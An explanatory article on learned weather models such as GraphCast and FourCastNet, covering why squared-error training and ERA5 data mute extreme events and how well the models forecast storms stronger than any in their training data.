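# Extreme events in learned weather models: how training favours ordinary weather, and how far the models generalise

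## How do learned weather models work, and what counts as an extreme event?

A learned weather model is a neural network that forecasts the weather from patterns in past data instead of calculating it from the laws of physics. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google DeepMind all presented global learned models in 2022. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose forecasts are the usual standard of comparison, has run its own learned model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Learned models now mostly beat physics-based ones on average scores, but whether they do equally well on the heatwaves and storms that cause the most damage depends a good deal on how "extreme" is defined.

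### Physics-based forecasts and the ERA5 record

A conventional forecast, or numerical weather prediction (NWP), starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Satellites, weather stations and aircraft supply millions of observations, but these have gaps and errors, so forecasters combine them with a short forecast from a few hours earlier. This process, called data assimilation, produces a complete picture of the atmosphere at one moment, called the analysis. A supercomputer then steps that state forward in time. ECMWF's model solves equations for the motion of air at scales larger than the grid spacing, which is about 9 km in its single high-resolution forecast, HRES. For clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for the grid, it uses formulas that approximate their effect on temperature, moisture and wind.

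Reanalysis applies the same procedure to the past. A weather centre runs one modern forecasting system over decades of archived observations to produce a record that is complete in space and consistent in time. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis calls the result "maps without gaps". ECMWF's current reanalysis, ERA5, provides hourly estimates from January 1940 to the present, on a 31 km grid with 137 levels up to a height of 80 km.

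Most learned models train on ERA5, so its flaws carry over to them. One flaw is that ERA5 can show a violent storm as weaker than it was. When Storm Egon reached the French coast near Dieppe in January 2017, instruments measured a top gust of 40.6 metres per second. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that ERA5 has 32.7 for the same storm, while early runs of its finer-grained successor, due from late 2027, give 38.7.

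### From one state to the next

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a good model to follow step by step. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, lay a grid of 0.25 degrees over the globe, about 28 km between points at the equator and 1,038,240 points in all. Each point carries 227 numbers: five surface variables, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, and six atmospheric variables at each of 37 pressure levels. One global state thus comes to some 236 million numbers. The network takes two such states, the present one and the one from six hours before, and computes the change over the next six hours:

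state(t + 6 h) = state(t) + f( state(t), state(t − 6 h) )

Here f is the network, which has 36.7 million adjustable parameters and contains no equations of motion. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own forecasts as input. The second step uses one real state and one forecast state, and from the third step on the network uses only its own output. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on a single machine-learning chip, compared with about an hour for HRES on a supercomputer.

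Training uses the same loop. Lam and colleagues started the network from ERA5 states between 1979 and 2017, compared its forecasts with the ERA5 data for the following hours, and adjusted its parameters to reduce the average squared error. They began with single steps and worked up to chains of twelve, or three days, which improved forecasts made further ahead of the event (at longer lead times). They kept the years from 2018 onward for testing.

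Other models step through the forecast differently. GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, forecasts in twelve-hour steps. *Advances and prospects of deep learning for medium-range extreme weather forecasting* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024) describes how Huawei's Pangu-Weather combines steps of different lengths to save computation, and how FuXi, a Chinese model, passes the forecast along a chain of networks, each tuned for a different range of lead times.

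All of these models need a starting state, which nearly always comes from a physics-based system. When ECMWF tested an upgrade to its analysis before introducing it in May 2026, the new starting states raised the two-metre temperature errors of its learned model, AIFS, by up to 20%. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes the remedy, which was further training on samples of the new analysis. Some groups are trying to reduce this dependence. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) presents experimental forecasts made directly from observations, without an analysis.

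### Single forecasts and ensembles

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single forecast from a given starting state. But the atmosphere is chaotic and nobody can know its exact state, which ECMWF's *Modelling and Prediction* describes as a limit on every forecast the centre makes. Small differences at the start grow into different weather within days. Weather centres therefore also run ensembles, sets of forecasts that begin from slightly different states. ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble has about 50 members. If ten of them predict a storm on a given coast, forecasters can put the chance at roughly one in five, provided the ensemble has the right spread.

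Learned ensembles get much of their spread from random numbers. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest global model, which produces 64 forecasts of 15 days each by injecting noise into the network. Its training minimises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a whole forecast distribution is from the outcome. ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, uses a related method. GraphCast's training instead minimised the squared error of a single forecast. The difference matters for extremes because training on squared error pulls a single forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes, whereas a few members of an ensemble can show a disaster that the rest do not.

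### Average scores in 2026

Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast had lower error than HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. They scored each model against its own record of what happened, using ERA5 for GraphCast and the starting states of later HRES forecasts (HRES-fc0) for HRES. GenCast, which produces ensemble forecasts, beat the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

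Results from daily operation support this. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that both the single and the ensemble version of AIFS outperform their physics-based counterparts on most variables, typically with errors 5 to 15% smaller in the medium range. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but makes the cyclones too weak. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), which gives the first results of a comparison supported by the World Meteorological Organization, similarly finds the learned models highly accurate out to ten days but unphysically smooth. WeatherNext 3 has since set a new record for probabilistic forecasts.

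Learned models do not always beat physics-based ones, even on ordinary weather. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, checked wind forecasts from July to November 2025 against measurements at 9,246 stations around the world and found the IFS ensemble substantially better than AIFS ENS at every lead time. ECMWF's own advisory committee, by contrast, credited AIFS with better wind forecasts, especially over Europe and most clearly over flat ground. The choice of stations probably explains some of the disagreement. Grid size may explain more, since AIFS works at about 30 km and the IFS ensemble at 9 km. Applying a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts also closed much of the gap between them, which suggests that systematic bias caused a large part of it.

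### Three grades of extreme

Researchers use "extreme" for events of very different rarity. Watson (2022), in *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes*, measures rarity by return period, the average time between events at least as severe. Many studies count the top 10% or 1% of days as extreme, and such days occur at any one place every 10 to 100 days on average. Watson reserves the word for events with return periods of more than a few years. The 2021 heatwave in north-western North America, which beat the previous record in Portland, Oregon, by 5 °C, had an estimated return period of about 1,000 years.

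For a learned model, what counts is rarity relative to the training data, and here three grades need separate names:

- A *rare but sampled* event has precedents in the training data at the same place.
- A *record-breaking* event exceeds everything in the training period at that place and time of year. Similar events may still have happened elsewhere.
- A *gray swan* is physically possible but has no example anywhere in the training data.

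The grade of an extreme event affects which past examples a network can learn from. London reaches 32 °C in many summers, so a network trained on the years 1979 to 2017 has seen plenty of such days there. London did not reach 40 °C until July 2022, so the same network has no London example of that heat. But Seville passes 40 °C every summer, and the network might apply what it learned there to London, which researchers call translocation. A reading of 58 °C in Death Valley would break the world record, so the network would have no example from anywhere on Earth. It would have to extrapolate, that is, forecast a stronger event than any it was trained on.

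Translocation does seem to happen. In April 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, and both GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues report the explanation that the training data included dynamically similar storms from other regions. This explanation is based on experiments by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, who therefore distinguish events that are new to one region from events that are new everywhere. The Dubai forecasts are evidence only about events that are new to one region. They also don't guarantee that the models can forecast every local record, since 40 °C in London occurs over different ground and under different winds than 40 °C in Seville.

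Thirty-nine years of training data contain about 14,000 days, so each place has around 140 days in its hottest 1%. An event with a return period of 100 years has only about a one-in-three chance of occurring at a given place during that time. Across the globe, however, the same data include a great many hundred-year events because there are so many places where one can occur. Records are defined relative to the time of year, so a 25 °C day in March can be a record in a town that reaches 35 °C every July.

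### Extremes as a secondary task

Standard training does not use these grades, or any line between extreme and ordinary weather. An error inside a hurricane goes into the same average as an error under a clear sky. In this sense extremes are a secondary task for learned models, and any skill they have on them is a by-product of learning to forecast weather in general. Lam and colleagues list tropical cyclones and extreme temperatures among the uses for which GraphCast is "not specifically trained". Olivetti and Messori make the same point about most large-scale learned models, whose developers aimed at average skill.

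A learned model can be very good at forecasting something it was not specifically trained to predict. GraphCast had no training target for cyclone tracks, yet when Lam and colleagues ran a standard tracking program on its output for 2018 to 2021, its median track error was lower than that of HRES, and the advantage was statistically significant from 18 hours to almost five days ahead. Messori and colleagues point out that physics-based models also use approximate formulas for small-scale processes, which may work well in most conditions and worse in extreme ones, although the range of past weather does not limit the equations as it may limit a network. Training is also beginning to target cyclones directly, as when Rasp and colleagues trained WeatherNext 3 on historical records of cyclone position and strength.

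Watson's 2022 article was an early statement of the concern. He warned that if researchers perfected models on typical weather before turning to extremes, they might find they had chosen the wrong methods and wasted years of effort. He found six studies that had tested machine learning on events with return periods of more than a few years, and all six reported reasonable skill. In one, on river flow in the United States, the researchers removed every event rarer than once in five years from the training data, and the network still scored well on floods with return periods above 100 years. Watson acknowledged that six favourable results are thin evidence, and researchers may be slower to publish failures. He asked developers to set aside the most severe events before building a model and to report scores for them separately.

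Two years later, Olivetti and Messori surveyed seven leading global models and still had to list performance on extremes as "unknown" for three of them. By the autumn of 2026, Messori and colleagues had collected 73 peer-reviewed papers comparing learned and physics-based forecasts of extremes. Only a few dealt explicitly with record-breaking events, and these mostly favoured the physics-based models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) disputes this finding for heat.

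## Why do the training loss and the training data favour ordinary weather?

Training minimises a single number, the loss function, which for most single-forecast models is an average of forecast errors over the whole globe and several decades. Two separate problems limit skill on extremes. First, the forecast with the smallest average error is milder than real weather, even for a perfect learner with unlimited data. Second, extremes are so rare that the data contain few examples of them and they barely affect the average error. Errors in ERA5 add to both problems.

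### The GraphCast loss, term by term

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise this quantity:

L = average over d, τ and i of [ Σ_j s_j · w_j · a_i · (forecast − ERA5)² ]

Here d is a forecast's start time, τ is its lead time, i is a grid point, and j runs over the 227 numbers that describe the weather at each point. All start times and lead times count equally.

The formula is based on the squared error, so a forecast that is 4 °C too warm or too cold adds four times as much to the loss as one that is 2 °C out.

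The factor s_j puts different quantities on a common scale. Humidity values are in the thousandths of a kilogram and pressure values in the tens of thousands of pascals, so without scaling, the quantities with the largest numbers would dominate the loss. Lam and colleagues divided each squared error by the variance of that quantity's six-hour changes. If temperature at a given height typically changes by 3 °C in six hours, an error of 3 °C counts as 1 and an error of 6 °C counts as 4. Each quantity has a single scale for the whole globe, so an error of 3 °C counts the same in Siberia, where such swings are routine, as in Singapore, where a few degrees separate a normal afternoon from a record.

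The factor a_i is the area of the grid cell. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a cell at 60 degrees north has half the area of one at the equator and gets half the weight. Messori and colleagues suggest that such weights may help explain why two learned models beat HRES on temperature extremes in the tropics but did worse than HRES at higher latitudes. But the weights only offset the crowding of grid points near the poles, and every square kilometre still counts equally, so there may well be another cause.

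The last factor, w_j, sets how much each variable and height matters. Within each atmospheric variable, the weight is proportional to air pressure, which stands in for density, so the thick air near the ground counts most. For the surface variables, Lam and colleagues tuned the weights by hand until the model did about equally well on all variables in its validation data. The weights add up to 7.4:

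| Part of the forecast | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Six atmospheric variables, each over 37 levels | 6.0 | 81% |
| Temperature at two metres | 1.0 | 13.5% |
| Wind at ten metres (two components) | 0.2 | 2.7% |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.1 | 1.4% |
| Rain and snow over six hours | 0.1 | 1.4% |

Two-metre temperature thus has as much weight in the loss as temperature at all 37 levels combined. Surface wind, sea-level pressure and rain, which largely define a destructive storm, together have about 5% of the weight. *GraphCast-Mamba* (2026), which extends the model, still uses the same weights.

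None of these factors depends on how unusual the weather is, because the ERA5 value enters the formula only through its difference from the forecast. Extremes can have extra influence only indirectly, if the model makes larger errors on them and squaring increases those errors' share of the loss.

Other models use variations on the same formula. The German weather service's operational model also minimises a weighted squared error, with weights that rise from 1 at the top of the atmosphere to 5 at the lowest level, according to *AICON* (2026). FuXi and Microsoft's Aurora minimise the absolute error instead, according to *FuXi* (2023) and *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024). *VeinCast* (2026) describes the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows linearly once an error exceeds two scaled units. An error of six units then adds 10 to the loss instead of 18. This keeps a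 few very large errors from dominating training, but it also reduces the influence of badly missed extremes. All of these losses weight errors by place, variable or height, not by rarity.

### The forecast with the lowest expected error

Several outcomes are possible from any one starting state, but a single-forecast model has to give just one number. Call the starting state x, the eventual outcome Y and the forecast f, and let m be the average of all outcomes possible given x. Writing Y − f as (Y − m) + (m − f) and squaring gives

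E[ (Y − f)² | x ] = E[ (Y − m)² | x ] + (m − f)²

The cross term drops out because Y − m averages to zero. The spread of outcomes around m does not depend on the forecast, so the expected squared error is smallest when f equals m, the conditional mean.

Suppose the starting state gives a 90% chance of 30 °C and a 10% chance of 40 °C. Forecasting the conditional mean, 31 °C, gives an expected squared error of 9, compared with 10 for forecasting 30 °C and 90 for forecasting 40 °C. The best forecast by this measure is therefore a temperature that will not occur, only 1 °C above the likely outcome and 9 °C below the possible heatwave.

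The forecast that minimises expected absolute error is the median, the value with half of the probability on either side. Raising a forecast by a tenth of a degree adds a tenth to the error for every outcome below it and subtracts a tenth for every outcome above it, so the forecast can improve until the probabilities above and below are equal. In the temperature example the median is 30 °C, so the forecast shows no sign of the one-in-ten heatwave. If there is a 30% chance of 50 mm of rain and otherwise none, the conditional mean is 15 mm and the median is zero. The mean and median are equal for symmetric distributions and are often close for temperature.

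Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, extend the result from single numbers to whole weather maps. They prove that, at every spatial scale, the variance missing from an ideal squared-error forecast equals the variance that cannot be predicted from the starting state. The proof holds for any type of network. They also ran ten learned models from 30 start dates. By day five, the seven they list as trained on squared error had lost variance at fine scales, while the three trained to forecast a range of outcomes had kept it. Their list wrongly includes FuXi and Aurora, which minimise absolute error, but that loss also pulls a forecast towards the centre of the possible outcomes. A more serious weakness, which Garg and colleagues acknowledge, is that the ten models also differ in design and data, so the comparison supports the theory but does not show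 that the loss caused the difference.

Averaging also mutes extremes in forecasts made without a neural network. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* compares HRES with the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble during record heat in 2022. HRES was warmer in more than 80% of cases. Both come from the same physics, but averaging the ensemble lowered the peaks. The paper argues that when a model trained on squared error produces a muted forecast, this follows from what it was trained to estimate and is not a defect.

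The theory shows how much muting to expect from a network that learns the conditional mean exactly. A real network only approximates that mean, and it can also predict extremes poorly for other reasons.

### How often an ideal forecast reaches an extreme

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Let Y be the temperature anomaly at some place, meaning its departure from normal for the time of year, and suppose that it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let F be an ideal conditional-mean forecast, and let r be the correlation between F and Y. Because F is the average of Y given everything known at forecast time, the covariance of F and Y equals the variance of F. It follows that

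r = Var(F) / ( sd(F) · 1 ) = sd(F)

The forecast therefore varies less than the weather does, and its standard deviation is r. The remaining variance, 1 − r², is the part that the starting state does not determine.

The real anomaly exceeds 3 about 0.13% of the time, or once every two years if there is one value a day. A forecast with r = 0.9 follows a bell curve 0.9 times as wide, so it exceeds 3 as rarely as the real anomaly exceeds 3 / 0.9 = 3.33. That is about 0.04% of the time, or once every six years, a third as often as the real anomaly exceeds 3. With r = 0.8, the forecast exceeds 3 about a fifteenth as often as the real anomaly does, or once every 31 years.

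The shortfall grows quickly with the severity of the event. The table gives the number of times the forecast exceeds a threshold as a percentage of the number of times the weather does:

| Correlation r | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.00004% |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for forecasts a week or more ahead. In tests by Garg and colleagues, the correlation between forecast and actual anomalies fell to about 0.6 after seven to ten days. They tested forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard indicator of large-scale weather patterns, so the figure does not apply exactly to surface temperature. Still, at that range a single forecast of this kind would almost never show a three-standard-deviation event, however good the model was.

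The ideal forecast also underestimates severe events on average. When the actual anomaly is y, the forecast averages r²y. For an anomaly of 3, that is 2.4 with r = 0.9 and 1.9 with r = 0.8. The shortfall grows in proportion to y, so errors that increase steadily with the size of an event do not by themselves show that a network has failed to learn about large events.

An ideal forecast is too low on days selected because the weather turned out extreme, but it is correct on average on days selected because the forecast was extreme. For example, when F is 3, the outcome averages exactly 3.

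Training penalises any attempt to restore the missing extremes. Multiplying every forecast by 1/r would give the forecasts the same spread as the weather, and they would exceed 3 as often as the weather does. With r = 0.9 the expected squared error would rise only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.20, but with r = 0.6 it would rise by a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.80. The stretched forecasts would also overstate anomalies, since with r = 0.9 a forecast of 3 would on average precede an anomaly of 2.7. Forecasting one realistic outcome picked at random from all those possible would double the original expected squared error, because the spread of the pick adds to the spread of the outcome.

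The example is too simple, because real anomalies do not follow an exact bell curve and predictability varies from day to day. A heatwave under a stationary area of high pressure may be easier to forecast than average weather, and the model would then mute it less than the table suggests. A thunderstorm is harder to forecast, so the model would mute it more.

More data would not change this, because the calculation already assumes that the network has learned everything that can be predicted from the starting state. The muted forecast can still be very useful. With r = 0.9, a forecast of 2.4 means there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the anomaly will exceed 3, about 70 times the usual chance. A forecaster who knows the model's record could issue a warning on that basis.

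*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tests this idea on real forecasts, for extremes of temperature, wind, rain and sea-level pressure. It applies the same statistical correction to single forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES, turning each into a set of probabilities before scoring it. After correction, the learned models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking barely changed at record-breaking thresholds. These results are a best case, because the correction is fitted to the same data used to score the forecasts. Even so, they suggest that much of what a learned model appears to miss about extremes is still present in its output, in muted form.

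### Few examples and a small share of the loss

The rarity of extreme events is a separate problem, and more data would help with it. The years 1979 to 2017 contain about 57,000 global states at six-hour intervals, but consecutive states are nearly identical. The 40 states in a ten-day heatwave, for example, record only one event.

A hundred-year event has about a one-in-three chance of occurring at a given place in those 39 years, but only a 6% chance of occurring there more than once. A thousand-year event, such as the 2021 heatwave in north-western North America, has about a 4% chance of occurring there at all, so the network depends on translocation.

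Training repeatedly on the same events cannot make up for missing ones. Lam and colleagues updated GraphCast's parameters 311,000 times with 32 start times per update, or nearly ten million training forecasts. Each state was therefore a starting point about 175 times on average. The network could train on one heatwave many times without learning how the next might differ. Watson raised this concern about large neural networks in general, which typically need many samples of a kind of event to predict it well.

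Longer training records could supply more examples of rare events, and ERA5 starts well before 1979. In early trials, Lam and colleagues added the years 1959 to 1978 and found little benefit, so they left them out. But this result is weak evidence about extremes, because twenty more years could improve forecasts of rare events considerably without much effect on an average score.

Even when the data do include an extreme event, it contributes very little to the loss. If a fraction p of cases have squared errors k times as large as the rest, their share of the total is

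share = p·k / ( p·k + 1 − p )

If the most extreme 0.1% of cases have squared errors ten times as large as the others, they contribute about 1% of a squared-error loss. They would contribute only about 0.3% of an absolute-error loss, because their absolute errors are only about three times as large. The extreme cases would need errors about 32 times as large as the others to make up half of a squared-error loss.

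The figure of 0.1% is realistic for record heat. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted 162,751 cases in 2020 in which the temperature at a land grid point was higher than any ERA5 value there for that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They checked 244,450 grid points twice a day, or about 179 million cases, so about 0.09% were records.

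A single disaster contributes far less to the loss. A ten-day heatwave covering 1% of the globe, an area about half the size of Canada, makes up roughly seven millionths of the training data. Even if its squared errors were ten times larger than usual, it would contribute about 0.007% of the loss.

These shares determine how much each improvement lowers the loss. Halving the squared error on the most extreme 0.1% of cases would lower the total loss by about 0.5%. Cutting the squared error by 0.5% everywhere else would lower it by the same amount, and a developer watching only the total could not tell which had happened. Extremes also have little influence when developers choose between versions of a model. Lam and colleagues chose GraphCast's design by its performance in 2016 and 2017, and a hundred-year event has only a 2% chance of occurring at any given place in two years.

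A small share of the loss need not by itself make forecasts of rare events poor. The conditional mean minimises the squared error in each situation separately, so a network with unlimited data and capacity would not have to trade accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. The share matters when data, parameters or training time are limited. Messori and colleagues go further and write that optimising average error rewards overall skill to the detriment of rare events.

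GraphCast offers some evidence that a small share of the loss matters in practice, although in this case the small share belongs to high altitudes rather than rare events. Levels at 50 hPa and above, about 20 km up, carry 0.66% of the total weight, and the stratosphere is where HRES did best against GraphCast. GraphCast was significantly better than HRES on 89.9% of all targets, on 96.9% when the 50 hPa level was excluded, and on 99.7% when the 100 hPa level was excluded as well. The stratosphere also differs from the air below in other ways, so the low weight may not be the whole explanation.

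A bigger network would probably not solve the problem. Garg and colleagues argue that, at the present scale, the choice of loss, data and training procedure accounts for far more of the forecast error than the type of network does. One limit of the data they list is that about 40 years of ERA5 contain few examples of rare extremes and unusual weather patterns.

### Extremes that ERA5 itself gets wrong

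The loss compares each forecast with ERA5, so where ERA5 is wrong, the network learns the error. ERA5's top gust for Storm Egon is about 8 metres per second too low, so if a network were trained to forecast gusts, the loss would penalise it for predicting the true value. A loss that scores a range of possible outcomes would not help, because it would also use ERA5.

Grid size is one reason to expect such errors. The strongest winds around the eye of a tropical cyclone, or the heaviest rain in a cloudburst, can cover a much smaller area than one of ERA5's grid cells, so averaging over the cell lowers the peak.

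The evidence for tropical cyclones is indirect. After each cyclone, meteorologists draw on a wider range of observations to compile a "best-track" record of its position and strength. Messori and colleagues note that the ranking of models by how well they forecast cyclone intensity can reverse depending on whether the comparison uses ERA5 or best-track data. This is to be expected if ERA5 makes cyclones too weak, because a model that had learned to do the same would score well against ERA5 and badly against best-track data.

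Rainfall is a known weak point of ERA5. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on ERA5 rainfall but left it out of their comparison with HRES because the data have "known biases". Zhang and colleagues also left rainfall out, citing substantial regional biases and a strong dependence on resolution. A network trained on this data can forecast ERA5's rainfall during a flood very well and still be wrong about how much rain actually falls.

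Zhang and colleagues also provide a comparison for wind and temperature. They counted how often the weather over land in 2020 broke ERA5's 1979–2017 records, first according to ERA5 and then according to HRES-fc0, which comes from a model with a finer grid:

| Type of record | Count in ERA5 | Count in HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | 170,136 |
| Cold | 32,991 | 109,155 |
| Wind | 53,345 | 338,235 |

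The two sources nearly agree on heat, but HRES-fc0 has more than six times as many wind records as ERA5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that HRES-fc0's higher resolution may be a reason. The gap suggests that ERA5's limits matter much more for wind than for heat, which usually covers large areas and loses little when averaged over a grid cell. But the gap doesn't measure how far ERA5 understates strong winds, because even a small constant difference between the two sources would push many ordinary windy days over the old record.

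Developers can raise this limit by training further on sharper data. One version of GraphCast received extra training on HRES-fc0 for 2016 to 2021, and ECMWF has done something similar with AIFS. But the sharper record is much shorter. Six years have only about a 6% chance of containing a hundred-year event at a given place, so the extra training gives the network more detail about strong winds but few new examples of the rarest storms.

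## Can a model forecast events stronger than any it was trained on?

A network learns what tends to follow states like those in its training data. The loss does not constrain its forecasts for states outside that range, so their quality depends on what rule the network has learned. The laws of motion are the same for weak and strong storms, so a network that has learned something close to them should be able to forecast a storm of unfamiliar strength, whereas one that has learned a separate rule for each familiar kind of weather would have no rule for that storm. Researchers can test this by removing the strongest events from the training data, training the network from scratch, and checking its forecasts of similarly strong events.

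### A network trained on half of a system

Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, ran an early test of this kind on the Lorenz-63 system, a very simple stand-in for the atmosphere. It has three variables, which change according to three equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The system is chaotic when σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. The point (x, y, z) circles one centre for a while, then crosses over to circle another. Its path eventually traces a shape like a butterfly's two wings, and the same equations apply on both.

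Scher and Messori trained a small network to predict the three values one short time step ahead. After training on a million steps from both wings, the network had an average error mostly below 0.03. When they removed one wing from the training data, the error on that wing rose to about 0.7, so large that the forecasts had "little to do with the real system". Forecasts that started on the missing wing went straight back to the other one.

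The results depended on the size of the gap. When Scher and Messori removed only the tip of a wing, errors in the tip were about ten times larger than elsewhere, but the forecasts were still reasonable. Long runs of the network also entered the missing region on their own.

To see why networks could not generalise to a whole wing left out of training, they examined a network trained on both wings. They picked out the roughly 20 units in each layer whose output varied least on the left wing, and fixed each at its average value. Forecasts on the left wing hardly changed, but errors on part of the right wing rose sharply. The same happened with the wings swapped. The network had therefore learned partly separate rules for the two wings, although the same equations govern both.

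A second system gave the opposite result. Lorenz-95 has 40 points arranged in a circle, each influenced by its neighbours. Scher and Messori forecast it with a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of parameters at every point. When they removed part of the system's range of states from the training data, the network forecast the missing part as well as the rest. One possible reason is that a state can be new as a whole while each small group of neighbouring points resembles a group in the training data. One version of the test was also easier because the network did not have to forecast anything stronger than its training data. The missing states in that version were those in which every wave stayed below a fixed size.

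### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied the removal method to FourCastNet, a global weather model that NVIDIA presented in 2022. FourCastNet steps 20 atmospheric variables forward six hours at a time and takes much less compute to train than GraphCast. They tested whether it could forecast Category 5 tropical cyclones, the strongest class, after training on no cyclones stronger than Category 2.

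The measure of strength was the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger cyclones. Sun and colleagues took ERA5 for 1979 to 2015 and removed every global map with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, a threshold that corresponds roughly to Category 3. Cyclones of that strength are common enough somewhere in the world that this removed a quarter of the data. They compared five versions of the model:

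| Version | Maps removed from the training data |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| noTC | All maps with a strong tropical cyclone anywhere, 25% of the total |
| Rand | A random 25%, none of them with a strong tropical cyclone |
| noWP | Maps with a strong cyclone in the western Pacific, about half as many as in noTC |
| noNA | Maps with a strong cyclone in the North Atlantic, about a tenth as many as in noTC |

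The researchers trained five networks for each version, starting from different random parameters. Each network took about a week to train on four high-end graphics processors. They could not save time by starting from an already trained FourCastNet, because its parameters would already reflect the storms they wanted to exclude.

The test cases were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. ERA5 underestimates the strength of cyclones, so this "Category 5" label applies only within ERA5 and leaves out some real Category 5 storms. According to the study's *Supporting Information* (2025), one of the 20 never happened and appears in ERA5 only because of an error in the underlying physics-based model. These problems matter little for the comparison, since every version was trained on ERA5 and tested on the same cyclones.

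For example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in September 2023. The Full and Rand versions predicted this intensification fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every noTC forecast showed Lee weakening from the start and then recovering slowly, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

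The other storms followed the same pattern. When noTC forecasts began a day before a cyclone crossed the 988 hPa threshold, the cyclone strengthened for about a day and then almost stopped strengthening, with its pressure barely falling below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the crossing, the starting state already contained a stronger cyclone than any in the noTC training data, and the model weakened it. This resembles the Lorenz-63 forecasts that returned to the familiar wing. A few noTC forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because they had become unstable and were about to break down.

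The network design, loss function and grid cannot explain why noTC did so much worse, because all versions shared them. Muting caused by the loss should affect every version, and may be one reason why even Full made cyclones somewhat too weak. The smaller amount of data cannot explain noTC's failure either, because Rand lost just as much and performed about as well as Full.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed gradient-wind balance, the relation between wind and pressure that holds in real cyclones above the lowest layer of air. Neither the Full nor the noTC forecasts did within about 200 km of the centre, so a lack of physical consistency does not explain the difference between them. That leaves the absence of strong training examples as the explanation. Consistent with this, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports a later finding by the same group that as few as five simulated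 extreme events can substantially improve a model's forecasts of such events.

### A failure that average scores do not show

The noTC version scored as well as the others on the usual measures. Its errors in large-scale pressure patterns and winds were similar, both globally and in the tropics alone. It also forecast Category 1 and 2 cyclones equally well and predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as accurately as the Full version. A cyclone's track depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare, so a model can predict where a storm will go while badly underestimating its strength.

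The failure did not show up in the global scores because cyclones are small. A circle with a radius of 250 km covers about 0.04% of the Earth's surface.

An ensemble would not necessarily have revealed the problem either. Sun and colleagues ran each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states on each of five separately trained networks. For Hurricane Lee, all 255 noTC forecasts showed the storm weakening. This agreement came from a gap in the training data that all five networks shared, although agreement normally suggests confidence in a forecast.

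The experiment tested only a wide gap, because it removed Categories 3 and 4 as well as Category 5 from the training data. FourCastNet could not extrapolate across that gap, although its forecasts of about 980 hPa did go slightly below the 988 hPa minimum in its tropical training data. A model trained on many Category 4 storms might do better on its first Category 5, just as the Lorenz-63 network did better with a missing wing tip than with a missing wing. The experiment does not show how narrow the gap would have to be for FourCastNet to succeed.

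### Learning from storms in other oceans

The noTC training data contained pressures well below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These examples did not help, probably because those storms work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A midlatitude storm gets its energy from the temperature contrast between warm and cold air, and its winds may be light even where the pressure is very low. A network that had learned how midlatitude storms develop would therefore apply the wrong relation between pressure and wind to a tropical cyclone.

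Training on tropical cyclones in other oceans helped much more. The noWP and noNA versions each predicted that every test storm in the ocean missing from its training data would strengthen, and many of their forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, the noWP version did about as well as the Full version on three of 13 storms. Overall, both versions did worse than Full. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because the two versions were trained on fewer strong storms.

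The western Pacific result is more informative than the North Atlantic one. The western Pacific accounted for about half of the maps removed for noTC, so the noWP version was trained without a large part of the strong examples, yet it still predicted intense storms there. The North Atlantic test involved only four storms, and the noNA version kept about nine-tenths of the maps with strong cyclones.

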